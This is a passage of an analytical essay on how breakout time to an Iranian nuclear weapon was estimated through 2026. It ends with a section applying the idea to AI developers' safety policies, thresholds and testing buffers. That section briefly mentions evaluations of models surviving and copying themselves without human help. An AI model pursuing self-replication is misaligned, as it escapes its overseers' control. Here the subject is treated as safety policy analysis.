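| July 2024 | One or two weeks | Blinken, via Semafor | 751 at 20%, 142 at 60% |
| March 2025 | Less than one week | Albright and colleagues | 607 at 20%, 275 at 60% |
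| May 2025 | "Probably less than one week" | Defense Intelligence Agency | 275 at 20%, 409 at 60% |

### Which steps shortened it

In July 2019 Iran exceeded the deal's cap on its enriched uranium stock and began enriching above 3.67%. By June 2020 it was running about 6,100 IR-1 centrifuges, up from the 5,060 the deal allowed. If its 1,088 kg of uranium was all enriched to 4.5%, producing one significant quantity would have taken about 1,280 SWU, compared with 4,415 under the deal. At 0.9 SWU a year per centrifuge, that would take 85 days with 6,100 centrifuges and 103 days with 5,060. By this estimate breakout time had fallen by 269 days, 251 because of the larger stock and 18 because of the extra centrifuges. The published range was longer, partly because some of the uranium was enriched to less than 4.5%.

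Iran resumed enrichment to 20% in January 2021 and began enriching to 60% in April. About 130 kg of 20% uranium is enough feed for one significant quantity, and Iran passed that amount in the winter of 2021–22. In December 2021 a senior American official called the breakout time "really short" but had no precise figure, according to Reuters' *U.S. sees Iran nuclear breakout time as really short* (2021). By March 2022 Iran could have made one significant quantity of weapons-grade uranium, with about 19 kg coming from its 60% stock and 9 kg from its 20% stock. This would have taken about 126 SWU, a tenth of the work needed in June 2020.

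Iran was also installing much better centrifuges. The Institute for Science and International Security's *A Comprehensive Survey of Iran's Advanced Centrifuges* counted about 1,889 advanced machines in September 2021, and by February 2025 there were 13,355. Albright and colleagues put Iran's total installed capacity at 58,763 SWU a year, nearly 13 times what the deal had allowed. Only 6,500 SWU of that came from IR-1s.

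Iran's stock of 60% enriched uranium did more to shorten a breakout than its centrifuges did. Iran would have needed 27 days to produce one significant quantity with its 2025 centrifuges and only the stock that the deal permitted. It would have needed five days with the deal's 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges and the 60% stock of 2025, because only the last 1% of the enrichment work remained. Neither figure includes set-up time. The centrifuges mattered mainly because they produced the stock. The 409 kg held in May 2025 took about 51,000 SWU to produce, which would have taken the deal's centrifuges 11 years.

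Iran could also produce 60% uranium faster without adding machines. On 5 December 2024 it began feeding two cascades at Fordow with 20% uranium instead of 5%. Output of 60% uranium there rose almost sevenfold, to about 32 kg a month. Behrouz Kamalvandi, a spokesman for Iran's atomic energy organization, later described the increase as a response to a censure by the IAEA's board, according to Iran International. Iran could not have sustained this rate for long, because it was using 112 kg of 20% uranium a month and making only 12 kg.

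### Sabotage and the killing of Fakhrizadeh

Sabotage resumed as Iran's nuclear program grew. In July 2020 an explosion at the Natanz assembly plant disrupted the production of advanced centrifuges. On 27 November 2020 assassins killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who had led Iran's weapons program until it stopped in 2003. On 11 April 2021 another explosion cut the power to the underground enrichment plant at Natanz. Brewer thinks Israel was almost certainly responsible for these attacks.

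Estimates of the damage from the April 2021 explosion varied. Intelligence officials told the New York Times that restoring production could take at least nine months, and an Iranian member of parliament spoke of thousands of damaged centrifuges. In late May, IAEA inspectors found 20 cascades enriching at the plant. A senior diplomat told reporters that 35 to 37 had been running before the explosion. If the diplomat was right, the plant had lost almost half its working cascades, far more than Stuxnet had stopped.

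Two days after the explosion, Iran announced that it would enrich to 60% and replace the damaged machines with 1,000 IR-6s. Writing for JINSA, an American group that promotes security ties with Israel, Misztal and Ruhe (2021) argued in *Iran's Newest Nuclear Steps Won't Make Up for Delays Caused by Explosion* that the damage outweighed both steps. Their view was reasonable for the first few months, since the 60% enrichment was done in a small research facility. But within a year, the US estimate of Iran's breakout time had fallen to a week.

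The evidence only partly supports critics who argue that the sabotage provoked the steps that shortened the breakout time. Within days of Fakhrizadeh's death, Iran's parliament passed a law requiring the government to enrich uranium to 20%, install more advanced centrifuges and make uranium metal. The law also required it to restrict inspections unless sanctions relief came soon. Members had been working on the bill before the killing, and President Hassan Rouhani's government opposed it. The killing probably sped up the law's passage and made it harder for Rouhani to resist.

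The case is similar for 60% enrichment. Rouhani called it an answer to the explosion, but Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, had already said in February 2021 that Iran might enrich to that level. Talks on reviving the deal had also just begun in Vienna, which gave Iran a reason to seek more leverage. The explosion seems to have determined when Iran took the step, but Iran might well have taken it anyway, though perhaps later.

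Fakhrizadeh's death may have lengthened weaponization time, although the law that followed it shortened breakout time. Brewer suggests that he mattered more as a manager and as an advocate for the bomb within the government than as a scientist, but cautions that outsiders know little about what he did after 2003. Israel had also stolen the old program's archive in 2018, so a new project might have had to repeat some of the earlier work.

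Brewer also defended sabotaging centrifuge production, which he thought could be worth the risk of escalation if it kept Iran from mastering advanced centrifuges while diplomats tried to save the deal. Iran later installed thousands of these machines, and the diplomats were unable to save the deal.

### What inspectors lost

On 23 February 2021, Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and the deal's extra monitoring. Inspectors could still visit the declared enrichment plants, but they lost daily access on request and could no longer track uranium ore concentrate or centrifuge parts. Under a temporary arrangement, the IAEA's cameras kept running and Iran held the recordings under seal. The agency hoped to use the recordings to fill the gap in its records if the deal was revived.

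In June 2021 an apparent act of sabotage hit a workshop at Karaj, near Tehran, that made centrifuge parts. Iran blamed Israel, which declined to comment, according to Sawt Beirut International. The attack destroyed one of the IAEA's four cameras there, and Iran took down the others. When inspectors examined the remains in September, the destroyed camera's recording unit and storage medium were missing, Bloomberg (2021) reported. Iran let the agency install new cameras in December, but inspectors could not rule out that the workshop had made parts in the meantime, which made Iran's centrifuge production harder to count.

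The temporary arrangement broke down in June 2022. The IAEA's board censured Iran, with only Russia and China voting against, and Iran ordered the removal of 27 cameras. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said about 40 remained, SpaceWar reported. In the IAEA's *Iran Turns off Twenty-Seven Cameras* (2022), he said the agency might still be able to check Iran's declarations if the gap in monitoring lasted no more than three or four weeks. Iran did not restore the cameras in that time.

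By May 2025 the IAEA had concluded that it had lost continuity of knowledge of Iran's centrifuges, rotors, bellows, heavy water and ore concentrate, and could not restore it. The agency's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) still gave the amount of 60% enriched uranium to the nearest tenth of a kilogram. Inspectors could also count the centrifuges at Natanz and Fordow, but they did not know how many others Iran had made.

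Those missing records mattered more as the 60% stock grew. By Goldston's figures, four cascades of IR-6 centrifuges, about 700 machines, deliver about 3,650 SWU a year. In a secret plant, they could have enriched the whole 60% stock of May 2025 to weapons grade in 52 days. Starting from the small stock the deal allowed, the same plant would have needed more than 14 months to produce one significant quantity. Iran would first have had to move the uranium out of storage, which inspectors would probably have noticed, but perhaps not immediately.

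Inspections at the declared plants were also becoming too infrequent to detect a breakout in time. An unnamed senior US diplomat, quoted by the International Crisis Group, warned that the breakout time would soon approach "the margin of error" because inspectors came in person only about once a week. If a breakout takes seven days and starts just after a weekly visit, inspectors may discover it only when the material is ready. Brewer urged daily visits, according to NTI's *Eric Brewer on the Iranian Nuclear Program’s Entry Into Dangerous New Territory*. Daily visits would leave about six days to respond, enough for an air strike that was already prepared but not for sanctions or a Security Council debate.

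### The argument over blame

Blinken blamed the American withdrawal, and the order of events supports his view, since Iran exceeded the limits only after the United States had left. Iran had accepted the limits mainly to get sanctions relief, which the withdrawal took away.

However, the withdrawal does not explain why Iran went so far. Iran could have protested by exceeding the limits slightly, as it did in 2019. Instead, it began enriching uranium to 60% in April 2021, when a new American president was already negotiating a return to the deal. No other state without nuclear weapons was enriching to that level. Iran replied, in comments that the IAEA circulated, that the NPT does not prohibit enrichment to 60% and that inspectors monitored all of it. Both points are accurate, but they also illustrate the problem Wohlstetter raised in 1976, that a state can get close to a bomb without plainly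 breaking the rules.

The deal's first important limits were not due to expire until January 2026, so their expiry cannot account for the fall in breakout time before June 2025. Opponents of the deal argued that the limits would have expired anyway. This supports their
 view that the deal was temporary, but it only weakly justifies losing the year of breakout time that the deal still provided.

The United States is therefore mostly responsible for ending the arrangement, and Iran for the stock of uranium enriched to 60%.

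### What a new deal could restore

Diplomats trying to revive the deal had to work out how much of the lost breakout time they could recover. According to Brewer, Iran could dilute its enriched uranium or send it abroad, and it could remove the extra centrifuges, though inspectors could no longer be sure of having counted them all. But it could not unlearn how to run the advanced centrifuges, or how to enrich from 5% to 60% without stopping at 20%. In the autumn of 2021, USIP's *Iran's Nuclear Progress* still held that a quick return to the limits could restore the 12-month breakout time.

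Iran's experience with better centrifuges shortens the estimate by changing what analysts assume it would do. Before 2015 they expected Iran to break out with IR-1s, because it had hardly used anything better. After Iran had run full cascades of IR-2ms, they had to assume it would rely on them in a breakout. That made it harder to dismiss the case in which Iran reinstalls 1,000 stored IR-2ms and breaks out from the deal's limits in about six months. Even if Iran gave up its entire permitted stock of enriched uranium and started from natural uranium, the 5,060 IR-1s and 1,000 IR-2ms would still need only seven and a half months.

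American officials came to a similar view. By early 2022 they expected a revived deal to provide a breakout time of significantly less than a year, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Asharq Al-Awsat. Brewer doubted that Iran would accept stricter limits to restore the one-year breakout time, since the deal's text never mentioned it. He considered the shorter time manageable because, with the deal's monitoring, the United States could detect a breakout and respond within months.

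Iran also made a lasting gain in producing uranium metal, which is relevant to weaponization. It made small quantities in February 2021 and metal enriched to 20% that July, saying it was for reactor fuel. Britain, France and Germany called the work a key step toward a weapon. Iran had done similar experiments between 1995 and 2002, so part of the gain was practice. In May 2025 the IAEA found that equipment for making the metal was installed and ready at Esfahan but contained no nuclear material.

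### When the number is close to zero

After March 2022 the estimates no longer followed changes in Iran's program. Over the next three years Iran's stock of 60% enriched uranium grew twelvefold, while the estimates ranged from less than a week to 15 days. Milley's figure in 2023 was longer than the State Department's a year earlier, although Iran had more than twice as much 60% uranium by then. Blinken's 2024 figure of one or two weeks was also longer than the 2022 figure, although Hansler and Atwood, in *Blinken says Iran’s nuclear weapon breakout time is probably down*, called it the shortest US officials had ever given.

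By then most of the estimate was set-up time, which a larger stock of 60% uranium does not shorten. If the waste is left at 20%, the 60% stock would have yielded three significant quantities in October 2024 and eight in May 2025. The breakout time was about a week or less on both dates.

Attention therefore moved to the weapon itself. Michael Makovsky, the head of JINSA, told Fox News that the enrichment "part is done" and that the question was now "the weapons part". An estimate that accompanied Blinken's remarks in 2024 put that part at a year or more. CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement* describes a US assessment from before June 2025 that Iran would need one or two weeks to produce the material for a weapon and at least three months more to build one. It also cites a figure of 15 days from Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, and mentions reports that Iran was exploring a cruder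 weapon that it could build faster.

In early 2024 US intelligence agencies still stated that Iran was not doing the key work needed for a testable device, but the Congressional Research Service noted that later assessments in 2024 and 2025 omitted this statement. In March 2025 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence reported in its *U.S. Annual Threat Assessment of Iran* that open discussion of nuclear weapons had emboldened their advocates within the Iranian government. The agencies still judged that Iran was not building a weapon and that Khamenei had not restarted the program he suspended in 2003.

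Albright and colleagues disagreed, writing the same month that Iran's weaponization work was steadily advancing out of inspectors' sight. Grossi later said that in June 2025 the IAEA had no information showing a structured program to build a bomb. That is limited evidence against their claim, because his inspectors had been unable to visit undeclared sites under the Additional Protocol for more than four years.

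The Defense Intelligence Agency also thought that Iran's leaders had probably not decided to restart the program. But it noted in May 2025 that Iranian officials had been threatening since April to reconsider their nuclear doctrine if anyone attacked their nuclear sites.

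## The strikes of June 2025 and the war of 2026

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, while Iran and the United States were still negotiating. On 22 June American bombers attacked Natanz and Fordow with bombs designed to reach buried targets, and a submarine fired cruise missiles at Isfahan, where Iran had plants for turning uranium into gas and metal. Israel also hit workshops that made centrifuge parts and killed more than a dozen nuclear scientists. A ceasefire ended the fighting on 24 June.

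### What the bombs hit and missed

When the war began, Iran had three enrichment plants known to be working. The bombing destroyed the only one above ground, at Natanz, and badly damaged or destroyed the two underground plants, at Natanz and Fordow. *The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme*, an October 2026 summary in the Korea Times, reports that both underground plants are widely believed to have stopped working.

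Iran's stock of enriched uranium probably fared better. The IAEA estimated that Iran held 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% and 184.1 kg enriched to 20% when the first bombs fell. In February 2026 the agency confirmed for the first time that Iran had stored uranium of both grades in a tunnel complex at Isfahan, according to a Reuters story in Newsmax's *IAEA Report* (2026). The agency and Western governments believed that most of the 60% material was intact. A few weeks later Grossi said that a little more than 200 kg of it was probably still in those tunnels, with some also at Natanz. The Congressional Research Service reports that Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said in March 2026 that the uranium was "under the rubble" and that Iran had no plan to recover it.

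The usual estimate of ten bombs from the 60% stock assumes that Iran would extract nearly all the U-235 in it. If Iran left the waste at 20% U-235 to save time, it would get nine significant quantities from the full stock and four from the 200 kg at Isfahan. No inspector has seen or weighed any of it since the attack.

Iran had also declared a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, the day before Israel attacked. Inspectors had to cancel a visit planned for the day the strikes began. Diplomats say the plant is in a network of tunnels that the bombing left largely undamaged. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran tells U.N. nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, the IAEA still did not know in November 2026 exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material.

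Iran has been digging another tunnel complex, known abroad as Pickaxe Mountain, about two kilometers south of Natanz since 2020. The strikes of June 2025 did not hit it. Yeung's *What is Pickaxe Mountain* (2026) reports that Israel believes Iran has moved some of its enriched uranium and advanced centrifuges there. Satellite images from 2026 show more traffic around the site than ever before, but they can neither confirm nor rule out that it holds centrifuges, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Trump désigne Pickaxe Mountain comme cible en cas de reprise des frappes* (2026). Iran denies any nuclear activity there and has not answered the IAEA's request for access.

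Any centrifuges in storage are harder still to count, because the IAEA had lost track of Iran's production in 2021.

### Months or years

Officials gave very different estimates of the damage, partly because they were timing different things. The later US intelligence estimate in the table comes from a Reuters report of 4 May 2026, which the Miami Herald carried under the title *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say*. Reuters attributed the estimate to anonymous sources familiar with the assessments.

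| Who and when | Estimate | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Intelligence Agency, preliminary assessment leaked in June 2025 | A few months | Delay to the program |
| Grossi, June 2025 | A matter of months | Time to get some centrifuges enriching again |
| Director of the CIA, June 2025 | Years | Time to rebuild the destroyed facilities |
| Israel's atomic energy commission, June 2025 | Many years | Delay to Iran's ability to develop weapons |
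| Pentagon spokesman, July 2025 | One to two years | Delay to the program |
| US intelligence, summer 2025 to May 2026 | Nine months to a year | Time to produce the material and build a bomb |

Grossi and the CIA's director could both have been right. Iran might need years to rebuild Natanz and Fordow, but it would not need either plant to make a bomb's worth of uranium from its 60% stock. A single cascade of IR-6 centrifuges, with less than 2% of the capacity Iran had installed before the strikes, could do that in about 25 days by Goldston's figures.

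The Pentagon's figure is harder to reconcile with the intelligence estimate. The Pentagon estimated how long the strikes had delayed Iran, while the intelligence agencies estimated how long Iran still needed to build a bomb. According to Reuters, the agencies had thought before the strikes that Iran could produce the material and build a bomb in three to six months. Adding the Pentagon's delay of one to two years would have put the bomb 15 to 30 months away. The agencies' estimate after the strikes was nine months to a year, which implies a delay of only three to nine months. That is much closer to the leaked assessment that the White House had dismissed.

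The Defense Intelligence Agency's May 2025 estimate of "probably less than one week" covers only the time to enrich the uranium, so it also cannot be compared directly with the post-strike estimate of nine months to a year. On a like-for-like basis, the strikes roughly doubled Iran's distance from a bomb, rather than multiplying it about fortyfold as the two figures would suggest. The agencies have not said publicly how much of the nine months to a year is for enrichment and how much for weaponization, so there is no official estimate of breakout time after the strikes.

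American and Israeli estimates are also based on different definitions of a bomb. According to CSIS, US analysts tend to estimate how long Iran would need to build a weapon it could deliver, whereas Mossad's estimate of 15 days, made before the strikes, was for a crude device.

The US estimate was the same in May 2026 as it had been ten months earlier. It measures how long Iran would take once it started, so the estimate changes only if Iran rebuilds or loses anything more.

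### From the ceasefire to a second war

On 25 June 2025, the day after the ceasefire, Iran's parliament voted to suspend cooperation with the IAEA. The president approved the measure a week later (UN News, 2025), and the agency withdrew its inspectors. On 9 September, Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo on a procedure for resuming inspections, including at the bombed sites.

The agreement came too late to prevent the return of UN sanctions. In August, Britain, France and Germany had invoked a clause in the 2015 deal under which the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not stop the sanctions from returning, and they returned in late September. The clause is a rare example of governments setting part of their response time in advance, which is hard to do if Iklé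 was right. But the three governments used it only after the bombing, when Iran had already stopped cooperating.

In November the IAEA's board passed a resolution on Iran's program, and Iran formally ended the Cairo agreement. Iran had taken no steps to carry out the agreement, according to an agency report cited in the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. By late February 2026 Iran had let inspectors visit every undamaged facility at least once, except for a power plant under construction, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026), but they had not visited any of the bombed facilities.

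On 26 February 2026, American and Iranian negotiators met in Geneva for their third round of talks that year. Oman mediated and Grossi advised on verification, but the two sides reached no deal. On 27 February the IAEA told its members that it could not say how much enriched uranium Iran had or where it was. The next day the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, killing the Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, and other senior officials.

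Accounts of the 2026 war differ on whether the attackers hit nuclear sites again. The Associated Press described strikes on Revolutionary Guard command posts, air defenses, missile and drone launch sites and airfields, and mentioned no nuclear target. Asharq Al-Awsat wrote that the United States and Israel both attacked nuclear facilities, as Iran also says. A Reuters report explains most of the difference. It said that Israel hit several significant nuclear facilities, including a uranium-processing plant in late March, while American forces concentrated on Iran's conventional military, leadership and arms industry. Iranian state television also spoke of an attack on Natanz, according to a caption in The Express Tribune's *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say*.

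Israel almost certainly struck Iranian nuclear sites in 2026. The evidence that the United States did so is weaker. The new strikes did not change the American estimate of how long Iran would need to build a bomb.

Reuters gave two explanations for this. The attackers had other priorities in 2026, and after June 2025 few important nuclear targets remained that they could destroy easily and safely. Brewer told Reuters that Iran still had all of its nuclear material as far as anyone knew, probably in underground sites too deep for American bombs. US officials had considered sending ground troops into the Isfahan tunnels to take the uranium.

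### Talks without inspections

The United States and Iran agreed to a truce on 7 April, but Iran kept obstructing shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil. By June the negotiators had narrowed the nuclear part of their talks to four issues: limits on enrichment, the uranium stock, the dismantling of important sites and snap inspections, according to Ynet's *US-Iran talks narrowed to four nuclear issues before attacks* (2026). New attacks then put the talks in doubt. American strikes were continuing in July, when US intelligence analysts judged the strikes unlikely to soften Iran's position. Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026), citing the Washington Post, adds that the analysts expected an indefinite state between peace and war.

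On 9 September the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council for breaching its safeguards obligations. Russia, China and Niger voted against. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) called Council action unlikely because Russia and China can veto it. A similar referral in 2006 had led to a series of sanctions resolutions, but in 2026 the sanctions were already back and Iran was already under attack, so the Council had little left to threaten it with even if its members had agreed.

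Araghchi and the US envoy, Steve Witkoff, held indirect talks in New York later that month. In the autumn Vice President JD Vance said that Iran must make a "meaningful" reduction in its enrichment capacity. It was unclear whether he meant its enrichment level, its output or its number of plants. Iran was not known to be enriching at all, so he might have been comparing a future program with the one that existed before June 2025. A limit on capacity would do little to lengthen breakout time unless Iran also gave up its 60% uranium.

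The United States had also demanded Iran's enriched uranium, according to JNS's *IAEA ‘can’t provide any information’ on Tehran’s enriched uranium*. On 9 November, International Business Times' *Iran says its enriched uranium will stay in the country* (2026) reported that Iran had ruled out sending it abroad. A week later, Mohammad Javad Larijani, a former senior judiciary official, said that Iran might enrich to 90% for nuclear propulsion. Stephen points out in *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb* that his statement was not an official decision and that there was no verified evidence of a move toward a bomb.

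Araghchi said Qatar and Pakistan were still carrying proposals between the two sides at the end of November (Rai, 2026, *US could hit Iran's Pickaxe Mountain nuclear site if strikes resume*). On 1 December Trump said the United States no longer needed an agreement, because its naval blockade was putting enough pressure on Iran, according to CBS News' *Live Updates*. IBTimes UK's *Trump Delays Iran Decision to January* reported that he had earlier said he would wait until the new year to decide what to do next. On 4 December he told an interviewer that it would "make sense" for Israel to resume its strikes once it had a new government. The same day, Iran's top security official called his country's seven conditions for reopening the strait non-negotiable, CBS News reported.

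### Why Iran keeps inspectors out

After the second war began, the only inspections reported in Iran were at the Bushehr power reactor, which runs on Russian fuel enriched to 4.5%. Iran gives several reasons for refusing access to its other nuclear sites. In a letter of 2 February 2026, it told the IAEA that the attacks and threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". In November it said it could not discuss inspections while the American president kept threatening its nuclear sites.

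Iran also says inspectors would help its enemies attack it. ABNA's *War of Statements at IAEA Meeting*, an Iranian commentary that argues the government's case, says the United States has access to the inspectors' information and could use it to find new targets. Kazem Gharibabadi, the deputy foreign minister, suggested the requests for access might be an attempt to learn how well the American bombs had worked. He said inspectors would not see the damaged sites until the war had ended permanently and Iran's conditions had been met. Russia and China backed Iran at the November board meeting. Al-Manar's *Iran, China, Russia Tie IAEA Verification to End of ‘Unprovoked Aggression’*, from a Lebanese channel aligned with Iran, reports their joint demand for an end to the attacks and threats and for credible assurances against new ones.

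The United States, Britain, France and Germany reply that safeguards obligations are not optional. They also cite Grossi's view that no technical obstacle prevents inspectors from entering the damaged sites. Grossi has said since 2025 that the safeguards agreement still binds Iran, whatever its parliament decides. In its November report, the IAEA asked Iran to consider letting inspectors back gradually.

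Iran's fear that inspections would reveal targets is reasonable. An inspector who confirms how much uranium is in a tunnel also confirms that the tunnel is worth attacking, and on 26 November Trump publicly named Pickaxe Mountain as the site he would hit if the strikes resumed. A temporary refusal would have been easy to defend a month after the war of June 2025, but it is much harder to defend after about 18 months, because Iran would behave in exactly the same way if it had moved the uranium to a secret plant. President Masoud Pezeshkian said in September 2026 that Iran would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement. Iran would then be trading access that the safeguards agreement already requires it to give.

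### Fewer machines and longer detection

Other governments get useful warning if breakout time is longer than detection and response time combined. The strikes affected all three, but in different directions.

The strikes lengthened breakout time by destroying centrifuges and the halls that held them. How much they lengthened it depends on what Iran could recover. The table applies the formula to one significant quantity and assumes that Iran could assemble either one or four cascades of IR-6 centrifuges, with each cascade delivering 912 SWU a year. It leaves out the time needed to dig out the material and set up a site.

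| Best material Iran could recover | One cascade | Four cascades |
|---|---|---|
| 60% uranium | 25 days | 6 days |
| 20% uranium | 6.5 months | 7 weeks |
| 3.67% uranium | 23 months | 6 months |
| Natural uranium only | 5.9 years | 18 months |

If the bombs had destroyed or permanently buried all of Iran's uranium enriched above reactor grade, Iran would need about two years with one cascade, even if it had a site ready. If it can reach the 60% uranium, enrichment would take under a month, even with 98% of its centrifuges lost. Set-up time would then matter more. It could be weeks if the fourth plant at Isfahan is intact and has machines in it, or much longer if Iran must start a new hall.

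The loss of inspections lengthened detection time. In November 2026 Grossi said that the IAEA, which should check such material monthly, had been without continuity of knowledge of the stock for about 18 months. If Iran had moved the uranium the week after the ceasefire, the agency would still not know. The inspectors' departure made little difference to other governments' warning of a breakout at the declared plants, where weekly visits already gave little. It reduced their warning of a sneak-out much more, because inspectors would probably have noticed within days or weeks if Iran had taken 60% uranium out of storage for use elsewhere.

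Other governments now depend on satellites and spies. Satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels in early 2026, but the IAEA says it cannot establish the purpose of the activity it sees at Natanz and Fordow without going inside. The United States has offered up to $20 million for information on the program. The offer may bring in informants, but it also suggests that Washington does not think it knows enough. US officials have said they are confident they would detect an attempt to build a bomb, but the statement the Congressional Research Service cites dates from August 2024, when inspectors were still visiting the enrichment plants.

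Response time has probably become shorter for an air strike but longer for almost any other response. American and Israeli forces are already in place and have spent months attacking Iran's air defenses. Secretary of State Marco Rubio has argued that this reduces the nuclear threat, because Iran could no longer protect its sites if it rushed to build a weapon. His argument holds only for sites that the attackers can find and destroy.

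Suppose Iran needs 180 days to set up a hidden plant with one cascade and 25 more to enrich the uranium, for a breakout time of 205 days. If an intelligence agency discovers the work on day 60, governments have 145 days to respond, far more than they had in May 2025. If it discovers it on day 200, they have five days. The breakout time is the same in both cases, and the public evidence does not show which is more realistic.

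### Force as a way of buying time

Supporters of the strikes can point out that Iran appears to have done little since then to restore its enrichment program. The US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, told Congress in March 2026 that Iran had not resumed enrichment, and by October not even Israel claimed that it had. Grossi said that month that he had seen no sign of Iran trying to repair or rebuild the damaged facilities. Before the strikes, the stock of 60% uranium had grown by about 166 kg in four months, enough for three more significant quantities. That growth has stopped, which no agreement on offer in June 2025 was certain to achieve. The pause has already lasted longer than the nine months to a year that US intelligence thinks Iran would need.

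Israel's killing of scientists may have caused further delay by making weaponization slower or less certain to succeed. Albright told Reuters that "knowledge can't be bombed, but know-how certainly can be destroyed". A team that still has the drawings can lose the people who knew which steps tended to go wrong. Iran may also be holding back because it expects another strike on any plant it rebuilds. If so, the threat of force is causing more delay than the bombs did.

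The first argument against relying on force is that two campaigns failed to remove Iran's uranium, which has already undergone almost all the enrichment a bomb requires. Months of war in 2026 did not lengthen the American estimate of the time Iran would need to get a bomb. The attacks also gave Iran a reason to exclude inspectors and continue any nuclear work in secret, as Iraq did after the strike on Osirak. They weakened the case within Iran for stopping short of a bomb, since being close to one had not prevented an attack. If Iran is holding back because it fears new strikes, the delay lasts only as long as the United States and Israel remain ready to carry them out, in a war that had killed 23 American service members by late November 2026 and closed a major oil route.

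A comparison with the 2015 deal also supports the critics. The US estimated that Iran was about a year from a bomb under the deal, and inspectors had daily access to Natanz. The strikes brought the total time back to between nine months and a year, but without inspectors. The comparison is rough, because the agencies' view of weaponization time changed in the decade after 2015, and the deal's main limits on centrifuges would have begun to expire in January 2026 anyway. The strikes alone cannot fairly be blamed for the difference, since the deal had collapsed long before.

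The public evidence suggests that the strikes of June 2025 delayed Iran by some months, and that Iran's own restraint, whatever its cause, has extended the delay. Claims of a delay of several years hold only if the enriched uranium is destroyed or out of reach, which nobody has shown. Even a successful raid on the Isfahan tunnels would recover about 200 kg and leave some 240 kg unaccounted for, enough for nearly five significant quantities if all of it survived.

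## Measuring the time to dangerous AI capability, 2023 to 2026

Breakout estimates for Iran had a fixed target and a physical unit of work, and for years inspectors could measure the uranium and count the centrifuges. AI breakout time is the time an actor would need to go from permitted or available AI systems to a defined dangerous capability. Since 2023, several AI companies have included rough versions of this estimate in their safety policies, although they use the terms "threshold" and "buffer" rather than "breakout".

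### What the estimate needs

The table compares the four inputs with their nuclear counterparts.

| Input | Uranium | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Target | One significant quantity | A capability threshold that each developer writes for itself |
| Distance | Separative work still to do | Effective compute, or the length of task a model can complete |
| Rate | SWU a year from the installed centrifuges | Doubling time of either measure |
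| Actor | A state with known plants | The leading developer, a rival, a thief, or anyone with a downloaded model |

AI measures tend to grow by multiples, so the distance is a number of doublings rather than an amount of work:

time = log₂(target level / present level) × doubling time

Separative work follows from physics, but effective compute has no such basis. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defined it as roughly the computing power that training a model would have taken without improvements in technique (Anthropic 2023). The company estimated it from the model's performance, such as its error in predicting text outside its training data. Two models with the same effective compute could still differ in how much they can help someone planning an attack.

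The choice of actor also matters more for AI than for uranium. An AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, so a thief who copies it starts where the developer stopped and can immediately make more copies. Anthropic allowed for this in 2023 by treating a model as dangerous if someone could add the missing capability for less than 1% of its training cost. Nuclear analysts make a similar allowance when they count uranium enriched to 60% as nearly a bomb's worth of material. As with uranium, work remains after an actor has the capability. Someone with a model that can help design a pathogen still needs a laboratory and people who can work in it.

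### Warning margins in the developers' policies

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, of September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on laboratory biosafety levels. A model reached the third level if it substantially increased the risk of deliberate catastrophe or completed half of a set of tasks related to surviving and copying itself without human help. Anthropic promised to pause training if a model approached a level before that level's safeguards were ready.

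In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic planned to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute. It also planned to test them every three months, because developers can improve a finished model by fine-tuning it or giving it tools. The tests were meant to flag a model while its effective compute was still a factor of six below the dangerous level. This sixfold buffer was larger than the fourfold testing interval so that training could safely continue during the tests.

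Suppose, for example, that a training run uses computing power at a constant rate and would reach the dangerous level on day 100. The model should start failing the safety tests around day 17, at a sixth of that level. If a test came just before then, the next would come on day 67, four times as far into the run, leaving 33 days to finish the analysis and stop training.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in May 2024, set both the interval and the buffer at a factor of six and aimed for tests after every three months of fine-tuning. In the same example, the second test would come on day 100, which would leave no time unless the tests gave more warning than the framework required. A critical essay, *DeepMind’s “Frontier Safety Framework” is weak and unambitious*, noted that the company described the schedule as an aim and did not commit to it. OpenAI had promised in December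 2023 to test at every doubling of effective compute during training, according to a passage quoted in *On OpenAI’s Preparedness Framework*.

In a review of the first year, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had not designed the tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer. The delay hardly mattered, but the missing buffer was more serious because the company concluded that its methods could not confidently predict how far a model was from a threshold. In October 2024 it dropped the fixed buffer and extended the interval between tests from three months to six, explaining that the shorter interval had made its staff prioritize frequent tests over good ones.

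Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force from 24 February 2026, no longer ties tests to effective compute. Instead, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, arguing that its models' risks are acceptable. The company also no longer promises to meet its full safety standards regardless of what its rivals do, and it commits to delaying development only in certain circumstances, such as when it has a significant lead. Under the earlier policy, it had committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

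Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) keeps the reporting interval but lets each report describe the company's models as they stood up to 30 days before publication. A model released just after that cutoff might therefore not appear in a report for seven months. Anthropic covers most of this gap by promising a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. For a model used only internally, the analysis is due within 30 days of when the company finds that the model poses significantly greater risks.

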